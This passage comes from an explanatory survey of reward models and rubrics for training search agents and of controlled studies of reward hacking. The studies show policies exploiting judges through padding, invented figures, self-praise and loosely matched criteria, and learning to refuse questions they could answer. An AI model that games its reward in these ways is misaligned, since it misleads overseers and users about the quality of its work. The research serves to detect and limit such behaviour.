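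## What happened to search agents trained on these rewards

A reward model that picks the better of two held-out reports 65% of the time could greatly improve an agent trained with it or make the agent worse, depending on what the reward model's mistakes have in common.

### One GRPO update

Suppose the agent writes four reports on the bus question and the judge gives them rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's average $\bar r$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s$:

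$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 0.187, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then moves the agent's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \,\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

where $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability of everything the agent wrote in trajectory $i$. The update makes the fourth trajectory more likely, including its search queries, and the first two less likely. It ignores the third. A clipping rule limits the change. With the common setting of 0.2, a word in the fourth report stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely than when the agent wrote it.

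Suppose the fourth report invents its figures for winter range, and a careful reader would have given it 0.5. The correct rewards are then 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the correct advantages are −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. The third report is the best and should have been the only one reinforced. The actual update does not reinforce it, and strongly reinforces the fourth, an average report with invented figures. One such mistake does little harm, but if the judge overrates invented figures on most questions, the updates keep pushing the agent to invent them.

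Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.63 produce the same advantages as the original four, so small random differences between a judge's scores can cause as large an update as real differences in quality.

### The Tencent and Fudan training runs

Lv and colleagues used their rubric generator to train search agents. For each question, the agent wrote eight reports, the generator wrote a rubric, and the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B scored the reports against it. The researchers set the distance penalty to zero, so only the clipping rule and the length of training limited how far the agent moved from its starting point. The agent trained on 32 GPUs, and the judge ran on another 192.

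The researchers' main agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, running in the workflow that keeps a memory, a plan and a draft instead of every retrieved page. They trained it with four sources of rubrics and tested the results on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The benchmark scores each report relative to a reference report, and a score of 50 means the two were rated equally.

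| Source of rubrics | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Instruction following | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 38.9 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 41.8 |
| Fixed general rubric | 48.8% | 40.5 | 39.8 | 48.2 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 41.1 | 39.7 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5 | 59.6% | 40.5 | 40.9 | 48.2 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
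| Generator trained on preferences | 65.7% | 48.3 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 49.3 |

The preference-trained generator improved the agent by 7.5 points, and the other three improved it by 1.1 to 1.6.

The agent's gains were not proportional to the accuracy of the rubrics. GPT-5's rubrics were 12 points more accurate than the fixed rubric but added only half a point to the agent's score. The trained generator's rubrics were another 5 points more accurate, and the agent scored another 5.9 points higher with them. Small advantages in accuracy can accumulate over a long training run. If a rubric ranks a pair correctly with probability $p$, correct rankings exceed wrong ones by $2p - 1$ of all pairs, which is 22% for GPT-5's rubrics and 31% for the trained generator's. The second margin is less than one and a half times the first, but the agent improved nearly five times as much.

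Some other property of the rubrics probably contributed. The trained generator's rubrics may have separated the agent's own reports more clearly than they separated the test pairs, or they may have rewarded the same qualities as the benchmark. Scores for comprehensiveness and depth rose the most, by more than 9 points each. The generator's training reward included a language model's rating of how comprehensive and logical its rubrics were, which could have favoured criteria like the benchmark's.

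Luck is harder to rule out, because Lv and colleagues report one score for each reward and no repeated runs. The three weaker rewards ended within half a point of each other, which suggests that scores do not vary greatly from run to run. The trained generator also helped in a simpler workflow, where the agent searches and then writes the whole report at the end. Tongyi DeepResearch's score rose from 40.5 to 45.2, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's rose from 35.0 to 41.0. However, the researchers compared sources of rubrics only in the first workflow.

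Each score also came from the checkpoint with the best validation performance. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it hides any later decline, so these scores can't show whether or when overoptimisation began.

Gemini did not grade the training reports, so the agent's gains are less likely to have come from exploiting quirks of the Qwen judge. But the two judges may share errors, and none of the four benchmark dimensions measures whether linked pages support the claims. The broad bus answer could score well on all four. The runs are therefore fairly good evidence that preference-trained rubrics raise a score given by an independent model, but much weaker evidence that a councillor would prefer the resulting reports.

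### Training on preferred search steps

The step preferences that Xiong and colleagues collected from GPT-4o can be used to improve an agent in several ways. Two of them need the critic, the reward model that scores candidate actions at each step. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of GRPO), the critic's scores serve as rewards for single actions, so a good query can get a high reward even if the run ends in a wrong answer. In best-of-$n$, the agent's parameters stay fixed, and the critic only picks which action to carry out.

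DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses the same pairs without a critic. For a state $s$ with a preferred action $a_w$ and a rejected action $a_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_0(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_0(a_l \mid s)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that an action's score is how much more likely training has made it. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy has to move to reduce the loss. Suppose the preferred query is about bus range in freezing weather and the rejected one repeats the search for lifetime costs. The loss starts at 0.69 because the policy has not changed yet. If training doubles the probability of the first query and halves that of the second, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.63. DPO learns only from actions already in the dataset, while PPO can also learn from new queries,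 though these may include ones the critic overrates.

The project page of *RAG-Gym* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports HotpotQA results in F1, which here measures word overlap with the known answer. The agent scored 41.1 with a standard prompt and 44.9 with a prompt that made it identify its unsupported claims and search for evidence on them. DPO raised the score to 55.2, and letting a critic choose among candidate actions raised it to 60.2. The step preferences therefore account for about 15 of the 19 points gained. DPO and PPO generally did better than training the agent to imitate preferred actions, and DPO did best overall.

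Search-R1 learned from final answers alone, so comparing it with the RAG-Gym agent is a natural test of process rewards. The RAG-Gym agent did at least as well on HotpotQA, which belongs to Search-R1's training domain, and better on unfamiliar datasets such as Bamboogle. Its average F1 was 3.2% to 11.6% higher, in relative terms, than those of Search-R1 and similar agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to step supervision, which they think makes an agent less likely to overfit to its training questions.

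The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the RAG-Gym agent also had a different prompt, labels from a stronger model and a critic choosing its actions at test time. The lower end of the range is also small, since a relative gain of 3.2% on an F1 of 55 is less than two points. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a controlled study of search-agent training, found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia searched in many of these experiments has missing data. Correcting this produced larger gains than the differences between training algorithms, so small differences in scores between papers may come from which pages each agent could find.

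A comparison within RAG-Gym is more informative about the labels, because it varies how the researchers trained the critic:

| Critic's training labels | HotpotQA, F1 | 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 | Bamboogle, F1 | MedQA, accuracy | Agreement with human experts on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 42.8 | 42.0 | 47.9 | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| Whether the final answer was right | 53.4 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 66.8% | – |
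| How often continuing from a step succeeded | 51.9 | 49.6 | 56.1 | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B's preferences | 51.7 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 56.8 | 57.9 | 63.2 | 72.0% | 85.9% |

On the three general datasets, critics trained on step labels did better than the critic trained on final answers only when the labels were GPT-4o's preferences. Critics trained on Llama's preferences or on sampled continuations did worse. The quality of the labels therefore seems to matter more than whether they describe steps or outcomes. None of these critics was trained on human preferences, and the GPT-4o critic may have done well because it learned some of a larger model's judgement.

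#### Reward hacking or sampling error on MedQA

More candidate actions per step usually improved the agent's results, with diminishing gains. On MedQA, though, accuracy fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates to 71.2% with 20. Xiong and colleagues suspect reward hacking, meaning that the larger pool more often contained an action the critic overrated.

The MedQA test has 1,273 questions, so the drop is about 20 questions. For two independent sets of that size, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, which is larger than the drop. But both settings used the same questions, so a better test counts the questions whose result changed. A net loss of 20 would be unusual by chance only if fewer than about 105 questions had switched between right and wrong, and sampling new candidates at every step could easily change more answers than that. The setting with 15 candidates also stands out only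 because it scored highest, so its score is likely to be partly luck.

The drop could therefore reflect reward hacking, or a plateau and some noise. The decline Lee and colleagues found with PRInTS is more convincing because they could describe how the agent failed.

### The case for doing without preference labels

Several groups have trained search agents with rubrics and no human comparisons. They argue that a model can write good criteria if it has the right information, and that comparisons collected in advance can't cover what an agent will do later in training.

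#### Revising rubrics during training

Some of DR Tulu's training questions came from Search Arena, but Shao and colleagues did not use its votes. Before training, GPT-4.1 searched the web for each question and wrote a starting rubric from the results. At each training step, it read the agent's latest answers to a question and wrote new criteria. Positive criteria described useful material in some answers that the rubric didn't yet cover. Negative criteria described faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. The researchers dropped any new criterion that gave every answer the same score and kept those whose scores varied most, because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers to the same question.

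In a demonstration on a single question, the agent began including Python code in a literature survey. This fault would have been hard to anticipate in a starting rubric. GPT-4.1 added a criterion against irrelevant code, and the code became less common as training continued.

The full run took 1,900 steps and about 9,700 GPU-hours. DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 63.7. On ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that checks citations, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 65% to 89%. Many preference labels capture citation support poorly, though a separate citation reward probably accounts for much of this gain.

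Shorter runs compared the types of rubric. The table separates ScholarQA-CS2 from the other three benchmarks, because its score rose under every type:

| Rubrics | Steps | Change on ScholarQA-CS2 | Average change on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general rubric | 500 | +7.2 | −3.8 |
| Written from memory | 500 | +9.8 | −3.0 |
| Written from search results | 500 | +9.4 | −0.8 |
| Written from search results | 650 | +7.1 | +1.8 |
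| Written from search results, then revised | 650 | +8.8 | +2.4 |

The first three runs started from one version of the agent and the last two from another, so only comparisons within each set are fair. The general rubric did worst, as it did in the Tencent and Fudan runs. Searching before writing the rubric helped. Revising it during training added 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, or 0.9 on all four, but these gains are too small to be confident about from single runs. Shao and colleagues expect the benefit to grow with longer training. They found that some benchmarks stayed flat for hundreds of steps before improving, and that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results.

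#### Building the question and the rubric together

A model that writes a rubric for an existing question has to guess what a good answer would contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead collects the evidence before writing the question and rubric. A model divides a broad topic into narrower questions and keeps those it can answer from retrieved documents, which produces a tree with about 55 nodes. Working upwards from the narrowest questions, the model then writes one research question for the whole tree and about seven criteria. More than half of the criteria require specific facts from the documents. A second model checks that the criteria are supported by evidence and match the question.

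With about 9,000 of these question–rubric pairs, an agent the same size as DR Tulu averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, compared with DR Tulu's 68.2. Training took 140 steps and 750 GPU-hours, about a thirteenth of the GPU-hours DR Tulu used. Some of that difference arose because the agent searched a local collection of documents during training, while DR Tulu searched the live web, where limits on requests slowed it down. The two projects also used different GPUs. The number of reports each agent wrote during training is a fairer measure. DeepRubric's agent wrote about 72,000, and DR Tulu wrote 486,000, nearly seven times as many.

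Zhu and colleagues also kept the training questions fixed and changed only the rubrics. Over 75 steps, the agent's average score rose from 60.8 to 67.1 with rubrics from the tree, 64.8 with rubrics written from memory and 63.3 with rubrics written after a search. In DR Tulu's results, rubrics written after a search instead beat those written from memory, also by 1.5 points. Differences of this size evidently don't carry over reliably from one training setup to another.

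The researchers also tested the rubrics directly, in one of the few tests where the correct choice isn't a matter of taste. They replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports written by the agent with plausible errors, such as wrong dates. Judges using the tree-based rubrics scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written after a search.

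The method has a built-in advantage in these comparisons because the model wrote each question to fit evidence it already had. The council's question about buses comes without a tree, and a model building one would again have to guess which branches the council cares about. Training on the same pairs stopped helping after roughly one pass, and continuing could lower the scores. Doubling the number of pairs allowed a longer run and raised the average to 69.4.

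#### Reusing criteria for the search process

With outcome rewards, the agent learns nothing from many GRPO groups, because its answers to an easy question may all be right and its answers to a hard one all wrong. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for how the agent searched. A language model compares trajectories that led to better and worse answers to the same question and drafts criteria about search behaviour, such as whether the agent stopped at the right time. The system merges recurring drafts into general criteria, reuses them across questions and removes them when they stop being informative.

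At each step, a judge compares pairs of trajectories on two of these criteria. The total reward is

$$R_i = F_i + \lambda\,(c_i - \bar c)$$

where $F_i$ is the F1 of the final answer, $c_i$ is the score on the criteria, $\bar c$ is the group's average and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. (The researchers also shrink the negative adjustments.) Suppose four trajectories all give wrong answers with an F1 of 0, and their scores on the criteria are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Ignoring the shrinkage, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The value of $\lambda$ makes no difference here, because standard GRPO divides it out. So in the groups where the outcome reward provides no information, the criteria control a full-sized update, and nothing in the final answers can correct a bad criterion.

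The criteria seem to have been good enough for the method to help. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with it averaged 61.1% accuracy on four sets of short questions, compared with 56.9% with ordinary GRPO. F1 rose by less, from 55.5 to 57.9. With the method, up to 42% of the otherwise uninformative groups became usable.

ARBOR can work without preference labels only because it has known answers. Liu and colleagues accept a criterion only if trajectories that score well on it also tend to have a high F1. Applying the method to open-ended reports would require another check, and human preferences between reports are an obvious candidate.

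### Relative and absolute scores

Researchers disagree partly about how to use a judge once a rubric exists. In the projects that score reports, the judge marks each report separately. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, had a judge compare the agent's reports with each other instead. In one version, the judge compares eight reports in a knockout tournament of seven comparisons, and each win earns a point. The researchers repeat the tournament with new pairings, add up each report's points, and rescale the totals so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

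They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with rubrics written by GPT-4o and tested it on DeepResearch Bench. The results after the second pass through the training data were:

| Reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 |
| GRPO, one overall rating per report | 32.1 |
| GRPO, ratings on each rubric item | 41.2 |
| GDPO, ratings on each item standardised separately | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 50.6 |
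| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best of ten settings | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues' best tournament setting scored 55.1, which is 4.38 points above GDPO, the strongest baseline in the table. They report a lead of 4.52 points, but that is the gap to the win-rate method, which scored slightly lower than GDPO. More importantly, they tried ten tournament settings but only one setting for each baseline, and the average tournament setting was only about one point ahead of GDPO. Scores also moved erratically as the number of repeated tournaments changed. One version scored 53.6 with two repeats, 46.0 with three, 50.3 with four and 55.1 with eight. Some of this may be a real effect of the settings, but it's hard to see why three repeats would be so much worse than two. If ordinary variation between runs can reach several points on this benchmark, the 5.9-point lead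 in the Tencent and Fudan runs is also less certain.

The same Qwen model judged reports in training and in these tests, so an agent that had learned to exploit its preferences would have scored well in both. Yang and colleagues say the method also worked with other agents and judges.

A tournament doesn't correct a judge's bias. In the worked example, suppose the judge repeats its mistake when comparing reports and ranks them in the order of its original marks. Over many four-report tournaments, the advantages would approach −0.99, −0.55, −0.11 and 1.65. The overrated report's advantage (1.65) would be slightly higher than before, and the best report's (−0.11) would now be slightly negative.

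Lv and colleagues' held-out pairs provide little evidence that judges are more accurate at comparing reports than at rating them. Without a rubric, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority 60.3% of the time when it rated reports separately and 59.9% when it compared them directly. For three other models, the two methods also came within about half a percentage point of each other. Comparison is more likely to help by forcing the judge to distinguish between reports it would have rated the same. GDPO could have a similar effect, because it keeps criteria with widely spread marks from outweighing the others.

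### What would settle the dispute

The strongest evidence for preference labels is still the comparison in the Tencent and Fudan runs, where the preference-trained generator's rubrics beat GPT-5's by 5.9 points with the same agent, workflow and training questions. A more basic argument for these labels is that when one model writes the criteria and another applies them, nothing in the process would reveal that people wanted something else. Revising the criteria during training can catch new faults, but only those that the model writing the criteria can detect.

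Results from different projects do not show a clear advantage, however. These are the agents' scores on DeepResearch Bench before and after reinforcement learning:

| Agent and workflow | Human preferences | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, 8B | No | 39.0 | 43.4 | 4.4 |
| DeepRubric, 8B | No | 38.0 | 43.6 | 5.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, search then write | Yes | 40.5 | 45.2 | 4.7 |
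| Qwen3-30B-A3B, search then write | Yes | 35.0 | 41.0 | 6.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, memory, plan and draft | Yes | 41.8 | 49.3 | 7.5 |

In the simpler workflows, the gains with and without preferences are about the same. The only larger gain came in the workflow with a separate memory and plan, where the trained agent made about 39 tool calls per task instead of 8. The agents differ in size, search tools and earlier training, so this table can't show that preferences are unnecessary either.

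Stronger rubrics than GPT-5's were also available. GPT-5 wrote its rubrics from the question alone, without searching, and no one revised them during training. The comparison doesn't include rubrics like DR Tulu's or DeepRubric's. It also changes two things at once, because the winning generator was trained by reinforcement learning both to write good rubrics and to match human choices. Lv and colleagues also trained a generator on the rubric-quality reward alone, but they report no agent trained with that generator.

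A decisive experiment would train copies of one agent with the same questions, search tool, judge and number of reports, and vary only the source of the rubrics. It would compare rubrics from the preference-trained generator, rubrics from the generator trained on quality alone, rubrics revised during training, and rubrics built from evidence. Adding another generator, trained on a language model's preferences, would test whether the preference labels have to come from people. Each version would need several runs because scores can vary a lot.

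People who open the links would then compare the final reports without knowing which agent wrote them. If one agent's true win rate were 55%, about 800 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the difference. At 10 to 15 minutes each, these would take about 130 to 200 hours per pair of agents, a small fraction of the time spent labelling the original preference data.

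## Controlled experiments on reward hacking under rubrics

An agent's reward can rise during training because its reports are getting better, because the judge is making more mistakes in the agent's favour, or because the rubric rewards reports that people wouldn't want. A more accurate judge would reduce the judging mistakes but wouldn't fix a bad rubric, so a developer needs to know which problem they have. The training runs with search agents did not measure the two problems separately. Two groups have studied them in simpler settings, where a language model answers questions without searching and a prompted judge marks the answers against a rubric.

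### One judge for training, three for checking

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each question had its own weighted rubric, and one judge marked every criterion as met or not met. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the 7B model's answers to 300 test questions in each domain against the same rubrics. This panel had no influence on training. Since the answers and rubrics were the same, any difference between the two sets of marks came from the judges.

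The researchers trained once in each domain with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then asked what share of the credit the policy had just gained was wrong. A criterion is newly credited at a checkpoint if the training judge marks it as met there but did not at the previous checkpoint. The credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. With $w$ for a criterion's weight, $N = 1$ if it is newly credited and $J = 1$ if the whole panel rejects it, the exploitation rate is

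$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Suppose a report on the bus question gains three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the criterion weighted 3, and two of them reject the criterion weighted 2. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%, because only unanimous rejections count. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure that is not limited to new credit.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
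|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge's mistakes don't become more common. Suppose random variation between answers produces 4 points of undeserved new credit at every checkpoint. If the policy also gains 6 points of deserved credit early in training and only 2 points later, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. This probably explains part of the increase under the weak judge, but it can't explain all of it, because the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off, so undeserved credit was accumulating.

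Training with the weak judge helped at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its scores work out to 19%.) With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge rose by about the same 25 points.

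It is less clear how much hacking remained under the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using macro F1 (out of 100). The strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which was one of the panel's judges. The panel may therefore sometimes have been wrong when it rejected a criterion that the strong judge had credited. The comparison used answers from older models, so it doesn't show how well any of these judges would agree with experts on answers from a policy trained to score well with one of them.

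Questions with known answers avoid this ambiguity. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems with judges that were given the models' solutions but not the correct answers. The most accurate judge accepted 16% and 22% of the two models' wrong answers at the start, and 47% and 54% late in training. The other judges ended up accepting 76% to 99%. A more accurate judge limited the damage but did not prevent it. The flat exploitation rate under Scale AI's strong judge may therefore not hold for other judges or longer runs.

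### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that a training judge had wrongly credited. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described how each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to the bus question:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the report says |
|---|---|---|---|
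| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36% | Says how far range falls in hard frost and names an agency that measured it | Range falls by about a third |
| Inferring content that isn't stated | 35% | States that electric buses cost more to buy | Running costs are lower, but the lifetime cost is unclear |
| Matching the topic loosely | 29% | Gives the price of a bigger grid connection | The council would have to pay for a bigger connection |

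A search agent could be especially likely to exploit such errors. Finding the price of a grid connection might take several searches, while mentioning that the connection costs money takes none. If the judge accepts both, training does not favour searching. The judges' instructions already said to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so strict instructions alone are not enough to prevent these errors.

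The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that grading against a rubric has these weaknesses in general. The proportions could also reflect these particular rubrics, which gave about half their weight to stating specific facts. The classification itself may be biased, because GPT-5.4, which classified the errors, was also on the panel, and its instructions assumed that the training judge had been wrong.

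### Credit wrongly withheld

The exploitation rate doesn't measure the opposite error, when a judge rejects a good answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that a few such rejections can have a large effect. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One judge, set to be strict, rejected 11 of the larger model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of those correctly.

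To check that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only those twelve by hand. The model refused 5% of the other former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

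A search agent could stop covering a topic in the same way. If its judge kept rejecting well-sourced figures on winter range because they differed from what the judge had learned, the agent might learn to leave winter range out. The exploitation rate could stay at zero. Even a panel of three judges wouldn't reveal the omission if all three had learned the same error.

### When the rubric leaves something out

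The second failure that Mahmoud and colleagues studied does not require any mistakes by the judge. They compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model. Three judge models from the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

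Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could be wrong, bloated or off topic. During training, the policy's score on criteria for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly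 tripled in length. It also added many more safety disclaimers, and the share of disclaimer criteria it met rose from 26% to 60%.

Longer answers contained more false claims. But when the researchers followed the same prompt through training, higher scores for including things went with more false claims, not a larger share of claims that were false. The policy seems to have added errors mainly by making more claims. The report could still be worse for a council, since someone might put any of the extra false figures in a budget.

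"Without the rubric" is also slightly misleading, because these judges had instructions too. The instructions defined each quality and told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. The experiment therefore compares a rubric that mostly rewards coverage with instructions that penalise padding and errors. It shows that training on the rubric can push a policy toward answers that judges following those instructions reject. It doesn't show which answers doctors or patients would prefer, because neither group was asked.

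The size of the effect also varied with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the two methods disagreed in the same way on 33% of prompts with a clear winner, rather than 70%. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on penalties (22.5%), but the policy did not train on them, so better-balanced rubrics can't explain the smaller fall.

Judge error and incomplete rubrics are partly related problems. When GPT-5.4 rated answers overall without the rubric, its ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. A policy gains less from padding its answers with loosely related material when the judge requires the exact fact in each criterion. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons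 against the untrained model.

A developer can find out which problem is present by having stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same reports. If the stronger judges withhold much of the credit that the training judge gave, the problem is probably the training judge. If they give the same credit but people comparing the full reports still prefer the old agent, the rubric is probably missing something.

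### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Marking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. For an answer $y$, let $\ell_{\text{with}}(y)$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}(y)$ be the average log probability per token in each case. The signal, which they call the self-internalisation gap, is the average over all the sampled answers of

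$$\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)$$

If the average log probability is −0.7 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.2. A gap closer to zero means that the policy is more likely to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

The signal depends on the answers written with the rubric meeting its criteria well. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, about twice the policy's highest score without seeing the rubric. The gap should therefore close while the policy is learning to meet the criteria, and stop closing once it is mainly learning to exploit the judge.

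In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because two curves that rise and then level off will usually correlate strongly even if they are largely unrelated. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. With the weak judge, both occurred in the middle of training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. Across the three model sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap was therefore an accurate signal of when to stop, but using it would have improved panel reward only slightly in these runs.

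The gap doesn't show whether a rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing until the last checkpoint, so a developer watching only the gap would have continued training. But judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one.

### Planting known biases in a judge

In an ordinary run, researchers don't know in advance which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty with CHERRL, an environment in which they plant the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer against its rubric from 0 to 1. A second checks only for the planted feature, and the training reward is

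$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers can follow the clean score and the bonus separately, while the policy trains only on their sum.

They trained Qwen3-4B with one of four biases at a time, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus had pushed the two rewards apart and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result:

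| Planted bias | What earns the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Warm or reassuring phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Lexical | Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Format | A fixed structure | Step 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | Praise for the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, and usually did worse at the task as a result. On a separate test of instruction following, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The policy that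 had learned to praise its own instruction-following answers scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bias.

#### Why some biases are found sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the order in which hacking began by comparing successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. For each feature, they divided the odds that a successful answer contained it by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For self-praise, this ratio was 0.57 on health questions and 0.53 on instruction following, so answers containing it tended to be worse and the clean score discouraged it. For the other four exploited biases, the ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and hacking began sooner. The ratios don't match the order exactly, because the lexical bias on instruction following had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest start. With six runs, the pattern is plausible but not established.

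They suspect that the two unexploited biases rewarded features that the policy rarely produced in those tasks. An experiment on maths problems supports this explanation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. Before each run, they measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two rates correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only 6.

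Suppose a search agent writes 256 reports per training step. If it invents a quotation in one of every thousand reports and the judge accepts 90% of those, training rewards the behavior about once every four steps. If it attaches irrelevant links in 5% of reports and the judge accepts only 30% of those, training rewards that behavior about four times per step. The irrelevant links are likely to spread first, even though the judge is much worse at spotting invented quotations.

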